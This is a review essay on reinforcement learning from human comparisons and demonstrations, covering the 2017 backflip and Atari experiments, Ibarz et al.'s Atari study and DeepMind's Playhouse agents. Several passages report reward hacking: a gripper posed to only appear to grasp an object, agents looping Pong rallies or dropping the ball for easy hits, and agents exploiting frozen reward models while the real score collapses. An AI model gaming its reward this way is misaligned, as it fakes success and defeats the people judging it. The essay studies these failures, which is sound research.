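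People sometimes press the wrong key, even when the better clip is obvious. The researchers therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%. If the two sums differ by 10, a wrong key press produces a loss of about 10 under the plain formula, but only about 3 with this adjustment.

To choose the questions, the researchers trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers. The software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had all three models predict the person's choice, and asked about the pairs where their predictions differed most. It asked most often at the beginning, and for the robots, a quarter of all comparisons showed an untrained policy.

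### The human time

The clips lasted one to two seconds, and each comparison took three to five seconds to answer. At that rate, the 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task would take between 35 minutes and an hour, and the 5,500 for each Atari game at least four and a half hours. Christiano and colleagues give a range of 30 minutes to 5 hours for the experiments with human feedback. These figures leave out some smaller items, such as the five minutes contractors had to spend playing each Atari game before judging it, and the time spent writing their instructions.

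A run on an Atari game lasted 50 million steps, or about 930 hours of play at normal speed. Even if no clip appeared twice, people saw only about 0.5% of it. Five hours of labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing cost $25, so Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would gain little. But three of them, Leike, Martic and Legg, wrote in DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (2017), that several hundred to several thousand comparisons were still too many for real-world problems.

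Teaching the backflip took under an hour of human feedback. OpenAI's researchers also wrote a reward formula for it by hand, which took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. However, the researchers gave the feedback themselves, so the shorter time comes from judges who knew the system well.

### Results against the true reward

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had a reward formula or a score. They hid this true reward from the agents that learned from human comparisons and used it only to measure those agents' performance. As baselines, they trained some agents directly on the true reward and others on comparisons by software that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

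With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched those trained directly on the true reward on all the robot tasks. With 1,400 software comparisons, they did slightly better, probably because the reward model also rewards behaviour that usually leads to reward, so the agent is rewarded sooner. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as the software's to equally useful, except on one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant. There they were clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

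Atari games were harder. With 3,300 comparisons made by software, agents matched or nearly matched direct training in Pong and the shooting game BeamRider. In Space Invaders and Breakout they improved considerably but did not match it. Training on human answers usually worked about as well as training on the software's, or slightly worse. In Q*bert, where a character hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, the agent trained by people never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg write that in games like Q*bert and Breakout the system "failed to work at all".

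The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the agent exploited what was missing. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Choosing questions by disagreement mattered less, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random.

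Clip length also mattered. In the robot tasks, the researchers would have needed far more comparisons to get the same result with single frames instead of clips. Longer clips taught the reward model more per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even very short clips, and beyond that their time grew in proportion to clip length. The researchers therefore looked for the shortest clips for which this initial time no longer made up most of the total.

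### Why it was worth judging a beginner

The evaluators in this study could give useful answers within seconds of the start, because they were asked to compare clips rather than wait for a rare success. For Hopper, the one-legged robot, the instructions were to prefer the clip in which it moved further to the right or, if that was roughly equal, the one in which it was higher up. Two clips of a robot falling over will nearly always differ on one of these points. The reward model then applied what it had learned from the comparisons to the hours of behaviour that nobody watched.

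This is a real answer to the 2020 argument, but most of the robot tasks tested it only mildly. Their true rewards depend on distances, positions and speeds, which vary from one moment to the next even under a very poor policy. Running has no single moment of success, and although a backflip does, it can also be partly right. OpenAI's hand-written formula for the backflip multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that increased with height, so a robot that merely tipped over backwards earned some reward.

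The racing game Enduro is a better test. The player scores by overtaking other cars, and an agent that steers at random rarely manages it. Agents trained on the true score struggled to learn the game, and so did agents trained by the software judge, which used only differences in score. People tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent they trained did better than the one trained directly on the score. Their partial credit made up for how rarely the agent overtook a car, and anyone making the 2020 argument would need to rule out this effect. This is one game and one run, but the comparison with the software judge makes the explanation fairly convincing.

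### Where short clips stop helping

The method depends on visible differences between failures. In games with rare rewards, the software judge often declared a tie because the agent scored no points in either clip. Christiano and colleagues note that the reward model still learns something from ties as long as they aren't too common, and ties never made up a large majority in their games. Contractors on the pendulum task were warned to expect many ties, since one fallen pendulum looks much like another.

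Clips save no time if the only visible difference is final success. In the earlier illustration, an agent succeeds once in 1,000 episodes of 55 seconds each. Suppose the success shows up in a single 1.5-second clip and all other clips look equally bad. Then about one clip in 37,000 shows the success, and about one random pair in 18,000 contains that clip. At four seconds per answer, an evaluator would work for about 20 hours to reach it, compared with 15 hours of watching whole episodes. Software that picked out unusual clips could shorten this, but three reward models trained only on failures may not disagree about the pair that contains the success.

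Long tasks are hard to judge from short clips, even when the agent is making progress. Someone who watches a two-second clip of a robot opening a cupboard can't tell whether that helps without knowing the robot's task and what it has already done. The contractors were told to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got there. This works for a game in which shooting an enemy is always good, but not for a request to fetch something from another room. Knox and Stone saw a similar limit for live rewards, and expected that their method might need changes for tasks where results come late or the trainer can't see part of the behaviour.

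Each of these reward models also covers only one goal. Christiano and colleagues trained Hopper to flip with 900 comparisons, a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah to run on one leg with 800, and a car in Enduro to stay level with the others with about 1,300. Teaching the roughly 320,000 different requests in DeepMind's playroom recordings separately, at an hour each, would take about 320,000 hours, while making the recordings took 18,700 person-hours. A reward model that understood language could share what it learned between similar requests, but its training would have to cover much more than an hour's worth of clips. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) raised the same problem for tasks such as cooking a meal or sending emails, where the extra feedback could become expensive.

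### Whether judging is easier than showing

The backflip is also something people can recognise but would struggle to demonstrate. Knox and Stone give the example of a simulated helicopter, which only an expert can fly but non-experts can judge. When they had 19 people train a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley (the Mountain Car task), the four without a computer science background did at least as well as the others. Warnell and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they also measured how well the trainers themselves played Bowling, and found that the agents often beat their trainers.

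Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed this in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, writing that for many tasks, it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. They allow for exceptions such as yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it.

Judging still takes some skill. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its gripper between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp the object. This fooled the evaluators until the researchers added thick lines to the picture to make depth easier to see. A person controlling the gripper would have known whether it was holding anything.

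Judging is also not always the quicker way to teach. Knox, Taylor and Stone (2011), in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, had 16 students teach two simple tasks, Mountain Car and balancing a pole on a cart, by live feedback and by demonstration. Agents taught by demonstration did better on both tasks. To demonstrate, the students used two or three keys, much as in a video game, whereas giving rewards was unfamiliar and took more preparation. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers compared only the students who used each method second, although very few students had started with demonstrations. They concluded that neither method is better in general. The belief that judging takes less mental effort also began as an intuition. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, later found that mental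 effort and ease of use differ significantly between ways of teaching an agent.

Easier work can still take more hours in total if there is more of it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues noted that demonstrations have to come from people who are good at the task, which may make them much more expensive than feedback, which non-experts can often give. But they thought it was unclear whether imitation needs more or less data than reward modelling. They doubted that imitation could compete in the long run, but thought it might serve as a "stepping stone". The 2017 experiments couldn't show which approach costs less, because none of their agents started from demonstrations.

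## Atari games with and without human demonstrations

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained game-playing agents on comparisons with and without demonstrations. Three of them had worked on the 2017 experiments. The team saw two problems with learning from comparisons alone. First, an agent exploring at random reaches few of the situations in a game, so its clips lack variety and the judge can't convey much by choosing between them. The Interactive Agents Group made much the same point in 2020. Second, people convey information slowly through comparisons, at "only a few hundred bits per hour per human".

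A choice between two clips provides at most one bit, as *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) notes. Ibarz and colleagues assumed 750 comparisons an hour, which would provide at most 750 bits, and ties and predictable answers reduce that total. By the same crude measure, someone playing an Atari game picks one of 18 actions 15 times a second, providing as much as 225,000 bits an hour. The actual saving from demonstrations was far smaller than this measure implies. If all bits were equally useful, 12 minutes of play would replace 60 hours of comparisons.

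### Imitation followed by comparisons

Training went through these steps:

1. An expert plays the game several times while software records the screen and the actions.
2. The agent learns to imitate the recordings.
3. The agent plays by itself, and a judge compares 500 pairs of 1.7-second clips of its play.
4. A reward model learns to predict the judge's answers, using the same formula as in 2017.
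5. The agent trains on the recordings again, now with the rewards that the model predicts for them.
6. The agent plays another 100,000 steps and trains on the predicted rewards. The judge compares some of the new clips, and the reward model trains on all the answers so far. This step repeats 500 times.

The agent's network estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, and the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. To make the agent imitate the expert, training pushes the estimate for the expert's action above all the others by a fixed margin.

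This push continued until the end of training, and the recordings stayed in the agent's memory throughout. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* describes the study as having separate phases for demonstrations and comparisons, but the demonstrations influenced the agent throughout training. In the 2020 argument, by contrast, imitation only has to produce a starting policy. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed the push, the agent did better in Enduro, where the demonstrations were poor. It did worse in games that depended on demonstrations, such as Montezuma's Revenge, apparently because a good start was not enough in those games.

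In one variant, the demonstrations also supplied extra comparisons. Software paired each clip from step 3 with a random clip of the expert and recorded the expert's clip as the better one. This added 1,000 answers to the first 500 without taking any of the judge's time.

### Nine games

Six of the nine games came from the 2017 experiments. The researchers added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they are very hard for agents to play well without demonstrations. Each agent played for 50 million steps and received 6,800 comparisons, or a half, a quarter or a sixth as many. The researchers hid the score from the agents and ran each experiment three times. They also trained agents by imitation alone.

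In most runs, a program compared the clips and chose whichever had earned more points. Human contractors made the comparisons only in runs where the agent had demonstrations and the number of comparisons was 6,800 or 3,400.

The table gives average scores for agents with and without demonstrations, all of which received 6,800 comparisons from the program. The playing times are calculated from the number of recorded steps, at 15 steps a second.

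| Game | Time spent demonstrating | Expert's score | Agent without demonstrations | Agent with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 20 minutes | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 12 minutes | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Hero | 37 minutes | 71,023 | no gain from more comparisons | 35,000 |
| Q*bert | 84 minutes | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Beamrider | 43 minutes | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
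| Breakout | 12 minutes | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Pong | 20 minutes | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Seaquest | 64 minutes | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Enduro | 47 minutes | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |

Demonstrations helped greatly in the first four games. Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so the program often labels a comparison as a tie. An agent that imitates an expert sometimes reaches the places where points are, which lets the program rank one option above the other. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

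A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, was enough to improve performance significantly, and half worked about as well as all of them. For Montezuma's Revenge, a fifth is four minutes of play.

In the other five games, demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro and possibly in Seaquest, and made no significant difference in the rest. The expert drove poorly in Enduro and every agent eventually drove better, so imitation held the agent back. Poor demonstrations did no such harm in Pong, where the expert lost by eight points on average but the agents learned to win easily with or without the recordings. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) summarises the study as showing that adding demonstrations typically brings substantial gains, but it did so in fewer than half the games.

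Imitation alone did badly too. Around 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat it in seven of the nine games. The clearest exception was Private Eye, where comparisons made the imitating agent much worse unless it also had automatic comparisons. In Montezuma's Revenge, the demonstrations got the agent started, but even with comparisons as well it scored less than a tenth of what the expert did.

Some of the benefit may also depend on the learning algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues used a different algorithm from Christiano and colleagues, whose agents had reached 13,000 points in Q*bert with 5,500 simulated comparisons and no demonstrations, close to the 14,000 in the table. These 2017 agents also scored 10,000 in Beamrider, more than twice as much as the agent with demonstrations, but nothing in Enduro. In some games, changing the algorithm made as much difference as adding demonstrations.

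### Whether demonstrations halved the human time

Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations "typically" halved the human time needed to reach the same level of performance. To compare games, they scaled the scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is the best result any of their agents achieved in that game. An agent with demonstrations, automatic comparisons and 3,400 answers from the judge scored higher in its worst game than an agent with 6,800 answers and no demonstrations scored in its median game.

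This comparison counts only the judge's answers, but an appendix also counts the time spent playing. At 750 an hour, 6,800 comparisons take 9.1 hours and 3,400 take 4.5. The demonstrations took 37 minutes per game on average, which raises the 4.5 hours to about 5.2, or 57% of 9.1. Including demonstration time weakens the claim only slightly.

The time saved varied widely between games. In Q\*bert, an hour and a half of comparisons and 84 minutes of play gave better results than nine hours of comparisons alone, so total human time fell by about two thirds. This may overstate the benefit of demonstrations, because the Q\*bert agent without them scored higher with 3,400 comparisons than with 6,800. Demonstrations can't be said to halve human time in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because the agent made no progress with comparisons alone at any number tested. Of the expert's 5.6 hours of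 play, 3.1 went into the five games where demonstrations brought no significant benefit.

The playing time also excludes the time the expert spent becoming skilled. The recordings came from a professional game tester, while the contractors who made comparisons needed only instructions. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* repeats a common argument that demonstrations are time-consuming and difficult to provide. In these games, they were difficult to provide but took far less time than the comparisons. A laboratory that had to train its own expert might not save that time.

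A more serious weakness is that most of the hours are estimates. The researchers calculated how long people would have taken to give the program's answers, and they had no agents that learned from human comparisons without demonstrations. Their experiments therefore can't show whether demonstrations halve the time human judges need.

Human answers worked better than the program's answers only in Beamrider. They were about as good in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors tried to reward steps in the right direction, which sometimes backfired. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised dying, which the game's score doesn't do, and the agent became passive. The contractors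 also made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers. Errors at that rate did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

Human judges probably could not have got an agent started in Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations. People can give credit for getting closer to scoring points, which a program that only counts points can't do, and this partial credit had helped in Enduro in 2017. But when the contractors tried giving partial credit in 2018, it left agents stuck in repetitive and fruitless behaviour, even though those agents had demonstrations to follow. The evidence is thin, because there was only one human-judged run per game for each number of comparisons.

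### Why the judge couldn't stop early

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether people can stop giving feedback once a reward model has been trained. They took the reward model from a successful run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The model had already learned from all 6,800 comparisons, so the new agent should have had an easier time than the original. But it did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The model's predicted reward rose steeply while the actual score collapsed.

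The agents had found loopholes in their reward models. A reward model trained on short clips can learn roughly when points arrive without learning the exact moment. If it also rewards the moments just before a point, for example, an agent may be able to collect those rewards repeatedly without ever scoring. When judging continues, the judge soon sees clips of this behaviour and prefers others, so the reward model learns to score the trick lower. The researchers saw temporary drops in performance with live judging, but lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models.

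More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't necessarily have helped, because they would still have been about an earlier agent. Demonstrations can reduce the number of judgments, but the judge still has to be available late in training. The schedule allowed for this by spacing comparisons further apart as training went on. Under its formula, about a quarter of the comparisons after the first 500 came in the second half of training, so stopping halfway would have saved the judge only about two hours. The frozen-model test doesn't show exactly how stopping then would have affected the agents, since it used new agents instead of continuing to train the old ones.

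Later work on language models supports the case for fresh judgments. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a small language model in four rounds. In each round, a larger model stood in for people and compared new responses to each of 1,000 instructions. The researchers then retrained the reward model and used it to train the small model. Exploitation of the reward model tended to decrease from round to round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and a little exploitation remained after the fourth. The reward model worked best when it learned from the judgments of all rounds.

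### A grid of 30 squares and a console game

Demonstrations can also help when a person rewards the agent live. In *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019) studied an agent that had to find its way through a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. If the agent never gets near the goal, the trainer has no chance to reward the right moves there. The researchers therefore recorded one trip to the goal and applied inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that explains the demonstrator's choices. The agent used this reward function as its first guess at what the trainer would approve of.

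Agents with this head start needed significantly less feedback and fewer steps. In the settings with the most weight on future rewards, they learned the best route in three or four episodes instead of five to eight. However, one author did all the training, ten times per setting, and knew which agents had the head start. The maze was also so small that a demonstration of about 20 key presses showed the agent most of the solution.

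*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) started with far more recordings, 9,875 hours of ordinary play from the Xbox team game *Bleeding Edge*. At the start of a match, players spend about ten seconds crossing an island to one of three pads that launch them into the main arena. The researchers wanted an agent that sees only the screen and always goes to the pad they choose. Random exploration never reached any pad. After learning to imitate the recordings, the agent reached one in 56% of episodes. Training it further to imitate 300 selected successful runs raised this to 89%.

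A program then compared runs, ranking those that reached the chosen pad above those that reached another pad, those that reached another pad above those that reached none, and quicker runs above slower ones. The reward model reused the agent's network, which had already learned to interpret the screen. With about 100 comparisons, it predicted the program's rankings with over 90% accuracy. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could make that many comparisons in less than an hour. When the chosen pad was the left one, even this reward model was good enough to train the agent to reach it consistently in roughly a day of play.

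The right-hand pad was much harder, and the agent succeeded only about 40% of the time after the same amount of training. The 300 selected runs had made the agent more reliable but less varied. Only 1% of its successful trips to the right-hand pad began at the starting points on the right, so in the half of episodes that started there, it almost never did anything that training could reinforce. This is a problem of coverage, which is how much probability a starting policy gives to the behaviour that later training must find. An agent can have a high overall success rate and still have almost no coverage of the behaviour someone wants. The researchers solved this by first having the agent imitate the 20% of its runs that the reward model scored highest. With this extra step and a reward model trained on 500,000 simulated comparisons, the agent learned to go right reliably within the same amount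 of training.

The estimate of under an hour of labelling is impressive, but it depends on thousands of hours of human play. The game's servers recorded matches anyway, so the recordings took no extra human time. Paying people to make them would not have been reasonable for a ten-second task. Jelley and colleagues revised the paper in December 2025 to argue that developers should train agents in general the way they train language models. A short walk to a launch pad is weak evidence for such a general claim, especially since the judge was simulated.

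### Harder tasks and a different order

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 Minecraft competition that tested imitation followed by human feedback on harder tasks, such as building a house or penning animals. Teams received over 600 hours of demonstrations, a model that had already learned to play by imitation, and up to 10 hours of human feedback for the final training. Human judges then compared the finished agents. The organisers' own agent, which used imitation alone, scored −0.32 on a scale where a random agent scored −1.35 and two expert players scored above 2. Two teams that worked on adding human comparisons, KAIROS and KABasalt, scored −0.36 and −0.38. The winners, who combined imitation with hand-written rules, scored 0.73.

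Starting from imitation didn't guarantee that a few hours of comparisons would help. But the result is weak evidence of what comparisons could have achieved with better engineering, because KABasalt struggled to get its reinforcement learning software to work with the large imitation model, and final training was limited to four days on one modest graphics processor.

Finishing with demonstrations before turning to comparisons may also be a mistake. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) presents a method that learns from both at once. Much like the automatic comparisons in the Atari study, it ranks demonstrations of good behaviour above anything the agent does, but it does so throughout training. It can also learn from failed demonstrations, which it ranks below the agent's behaviour. On four simulated tasks, it outperformed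 a standard method that first learned a reward function from demonstrations and then refined it with comparisons. Brown and colleagues point out that learning from both at once means comparisons can guide early exploration, while demonstrations remain useful late in training.

The best mixture of feedback depended on the task. Demonstrations alone worked best for landing a spacecraft and for a four-legged robot, while a two-legged runner did best with demonstrations and comparisons together. The researchers simulated all the feedback and set the amount of each kind by how much their method needed to perform moderately well, not by how long a person would take to give it. The mixture that gave the best results could therefore take more human time than the others.

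## DeepMind's simulated playroom: two years of recorded behaviour, then five million judgments

The Interactive Agents Group carried out its own proposal between 2020 and 2022. It recorded pairs of people in a simulated home, trained agents to imitate them, and only then trained the agents on human judgments. The people in the recordings made up the tasks, so the tasks were far more varied than playing an Atari game or doing a backflip.

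### Language games

The first recordings come from the Playroom, an L-shaped room whose toys and furniture change with every episode. One player, the setter, saw a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something", sometimes with a hint such as "Try to refer to objects by colour". The setter looked around and typed a request or question into a chat box. The other player, the solver, carried out the request or answered the question. The setter pressed a key to end the episode once the solver had succeeded or clearly wasn't going to, and the software ended any episode that reached two minutes. The team called these exchanges language games.

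The 24 prompts let the team control how often each skill came up, while the players supplied the wording and details. In one episode, the setter was looking at a red aeroplane and asked for "the object next to the magenta table". The solver instead lifted a blue keyboard that was by the same table. The team counted this as a success because the keyboard also fitted the request. Anyone writing a program to score the episode would have had to anticipate the keyboard.

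The players were contractors on an hourly wage who swapped roles every 30 minutes and changed partners every hour. Setters needed 26 seconds on average to look around and type a request, almost as long as the solvers needed to carry it out. The setters' time also produced useful training data, because the team trained a single agent to play both roles.

The 610,608 episodes averaged 55 seconds, which comes to about 9,300 hours, or slightly more than a year. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* puts the recordings at "approximately two years", which fits if each player's time counts separately.

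### Learning to copy, and to recover

The agents learned from these recordings by behavioural cloning. For one recording, the loss that training minimises is

loss = −Σₜ ln π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

Here aₜ is the action the person took at step t, and o₁ to oₜ are the images and messages up to that point. A step adds 0.69 to the loss if the policy gave the person's action a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gave the action 1%. Training to reduce the loss therefore raises the probability the policy gives to the actions people took.

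This sum counts all steps equally, although very few matter to the task. Players did nothing at most time steps, and a setter typed about one message in an episode of some 1,700 steps. The team cut long pauses to two steps and gave language a much higher weight, but agents that learned only by cloning still connected words to objects poorly. Two extra exercises helped, and neither took any human time. In one, the agent had to tell whether an image and an instruction came from the same episode. In the other, it had to tell whether, say, a yellow duck was in view, and the simulator supplied the answer.

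A cloned agent also goes "off the rails", as the team puts it, when its mistakes lead to situations that aren't in the recordings. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, can help because the agent practises in situations it has reached by itself. The team used a related method called generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL).

GAIL trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell human recordings from the agent's own episodes. In DeepMind's version, the discriminator sees a short sequence of images and the instruction, but not the actions. It estimates the probability D that the sequence comes from a person, and the agent receives the reward

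reward = −ln(1 − D)

The reward is about 0.1 for a situation that looks unlike human play, with D at 0.1, and 2.3 for one that closely resembles it, with D at 0.9. An agent that has strayed from the situations people are usually in can therefore increase its reward by returning to them, and it has already learned from cloning what to do next there. The reward keeps changing because the discriminator continues to train as the agent improves.

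The agent needed requests to practise on, but a setter agent that had just begun to learn typed nonsense. So in half of the practice episodes, the software rebuilt the room from a recording and replayed the human setter's movements and messages, while the agent acted freely as the solver. This technique, called setter replay, later became central to training on human judgments.

The team tested combinations of these methods on a simple task, putting a named object on a bed, using 40,498 recordings of people doing it successfully. An agent trained with GAIL but without cloning never improved on its random starting behaviour. Cloning alone produced an agent that put objects on the bed but chose them at random. The two together worked reasonably well, and adding the extra exercises worked best. The team concluded that GAIL was "better at reshaping a behavioural prior than structuring it from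 scratch".

This result supports the 2020 argument only by analogy, because the reward came from a discriminator rather than a person. A discriminator can easily tell a twitching robot from a person, so it may give nearly the same low reward to everything the robot does. A person might still have noticed that one attempt came closer to the bed than another.

### How people rated the first agents

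Raters watched recordings of each agent as the solver and marked whether it had done what the setter asked. The agent trained with cloning alone succeeded in 20% of episodes. The two extra exercises raised this to 37%, GAIL to 47% and setter replay to 57%. In live sessions with human setters, the best agent succeeded 59% of the time. The same raters marked more than 90% of the human solvers' episodes as successful.

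Plain cloning raised the agent's success rate from close to zero to 20%. At that rate, someone watching 55-second episodes sees a success about every five minutes, and each judgment can provide up to 0.72 bits of information. By the group's own reasoning about rare successes, that agent was already good enough for people to judge. The team later raised the rate to 57% without more recordings, by using more computation and making better use of the recordings it had.

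More recordings also helped, but each further gain took more human time. In comparisons using a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the data, each doubling raised the score on automatic tests by about the same amount. The last doubling, from half of the recordings to all of them, took as much human time as all the earlier recording.

The agent also learned to do things that nobody had specifically demonstrated. The team removed all 23,000 or so episodes with an orange duck in the room, and an agent trained on the rest still lifted orange ducks on request almost as well as one trained on everything. Recordings of other tasks also helped with positioning objects. An agent trained on an eighth of the positioning recordings and all the unrelated ones did better on a positioning test than an agent trained on all the positioning recordings alone. This transfer between tasks makes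 demonstrations a practical way to train an agent that has to handle hundreds of thousands of requests.

### A bigger house and a simpler method

In 2021 the team moved to the Playhouse, which has several rooms, and switched to five-minute episodes with about four requests each. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) lists 275,676 episodes for training and 34,399 for testing. Together they contain 2.94 years of play, or about 25,800 hours, almost three times as much as the first set. Each episode had two players, so the recordings took about 51,700 person-hours.

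The new agent, MIA (Multimodal Interactive Agent), had a simpler training method. The team dropped GAIL and the exercise that relied on the simulator's answers, but kept cloning and the matching of images with instructions. The matching is self-supervised, meaning that its training examples come from the recordings without anyone labelling them. MIA also looked at the scene only about four times a second and chose eight movements at a time, much like the action chunking that later helped robots. Trained on the old Playroom recordings, MIA outperformed the earlier cloning agent by 20% on average in automatic tests, so part of the progress came from the design rather than the extra human time.

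According to the paper's abstract, MIA had a 75% success rate with "non-adversarial humans", meaning setters who behaved as they would with a human partner and didn't try to make the agent fail. According to the results section, the rate was just over 70%, which is 75% of the rate people achieved in the same role. The second version is probably right, because the team's summary, *Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021), repeats it.

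MIA could also learn new skills from little extra data. It had never encountered the verb "to clear", as in clearing a table, and at first failed at it. After about one hour of recordings of people clearing surfaces, it was nearly as good at this as it would get. Learning to handle a new object, a drum, took less than 12 hours of recordings. In 2017, teaching a simulated robot a backflip from nothing had also taken about an hour of human time. An hour was enough for MIA only because 51,700 person-hours came before it, but MIA could go on to learn more verbs on the same foundation, whereas the 2017 robot needed a new reward model for each trick.

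### Marks within one episode

By 2022, the team had an agent that people could sensibly judge. Raters marked moments of progress and error within one episode instead of comparing whole episodes, which *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likens to comparing apples and oranges. Even if two episodes started from the same scene, they would be hard to compare after a minute or two, once one agent had fetched the wrong toy and the other had asked a question.

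The raters placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes. Some episodes showed a person instructing an agent, some showed two people, and some showed an agent with a second person who took over when it failed. Together, the episodes gave the reward model examples of mistakes, good behaviour and recoveries.

The team's "inter-temporal Bradley-Terry" model turns these marks into a score. A network calculates a utility U for everything that has happened in the episode up to a given moment. Training takes two moments from the same episode, t₁ and a later t₂, and distinguishes these cases:

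- If all the marks between them are positive, U should be higher at t₂. The loss is −ln σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁)), where σ is the function that turned score differences into probabilities in the 2017 experiments.
- If all the marks are negative, U should be higher at t₁, so the two terms swap places.
- If there are no marks, U should stay about the same, and the loss grows with the square of the difference.
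- If the marks are mixed, training skips the pair.

A single mark can be used in many pairs, because any moment before it can be paired with any moment after it, as long as no mark of the opposite kind lies between them. The team also created negative examples without asking anyone. In about a third of cases, the software replaced an episode's instruction with one from another episode, so a robot that had fetched a duck as asked now appeared to have ignored a request for a train. Imitation helped with judging as well as acting, because the reward model started as a copy of the cloned agent, which could already process the images and the language.

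### Practising on old requests

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

rₜ = U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ)

Suppose U is 0 when the setter asks the agent to put a duck on the shelf. It rises to 2 when the agent picks up the duck, falls to 1 when the agent wanders into the wrong room, and reaches 4 when the duck is on the shelf. The rewards for these changes are +2, −1 and +3, which add up to 4, the difference between U's final and initial values. An agent that keeps picking up the duck and dropping it earns no net reward if U returns to the same value each time.

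A small loophole remains because training discounts later rewards by 4% per step. A gain of 2 now followed by a loss of 2 after 17 steps is worth about +1 to the agent. The network's input is the whole episode, so it can learn to give less credit for picking up the same duck a fourth time, but only if raters have marked such behaviour.

The team used setter replay again for the agent's practice. The software rebuilt a recorded house, replayed the human setter and let the agent respond freely, while the reward model scored the result. No person had to be present, so each recorded request could be reused any number of times. But a replayed setter can't react, so if the agent asks "The white one or the red one?", it gets no reply unless the recording happens to contain one. The team also tried training setter agents to invent requests. In live tests, solvers trained with these agents did as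 well as those trained on replays, but they did worse on difficult requests.

The agent started from the cloned policy, as the 2020 argument recommends, and also kept training on the human recordings throughout, as Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents had done. This may explain why a reward model fitted before the agent's training held up so well. In Atari, new agents trained on a frozen reward model exploited its mistakes in several games. The Playhouse agent began with the kind of behaviour that raters had judged, and continued cloning kept its behaviour close to that. The team didn't test training without cloning at this stage.

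### What the judgments added

In live five-minute sessions, people judged the new agent successful 89% of the time. The paper variously reports this as 92% or 93% of the human rate. The agent also finished tasks sooner than one trained by imitation alone.

On the automatic "Position" test, in which the agent has to put one named object next to another, the cloned agent stopped improving after about 700,000 training updates, despite further cloning on the same recordings. Reinforcement learning with the reward model then roughly doubled its success rate. The resulting agent also did better than a cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters. Reinforcement learning helped more with physical tasks than with answering questions.

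Programmed rewards could not replace the raters. The team trained other agents with rewards from the programs that score its automatic tests. These agents did well on those tests but poorly when people gave the instructions.

To see whether a second round of judgments would help, the team concentrated on requests to build a tower. People asked the cloned agent for towers in 55,000 episodes, raters judged the results, and the team trained a reward model and a new agent. People then asked the new agent for towers in another 66,000 episodes, and the team repeated the process with all the judgments so far. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) reports that the cloned agent succeeded 28% of the time, rising to 57% after the first round and 72% after the second, compared with 61% for human players.

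An agent that only copied those players would have struggled to exceed 61%, so this is good evidence that judgments can make an agent better than its demonstrators. However, "human" here means the average participant. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), the team's study of its tests, found that on an earlier set of tasks the average contractor scored about 73% and experts close to 100%. Some people handled the controls clumsily, and some raters failed others for trivial faults.

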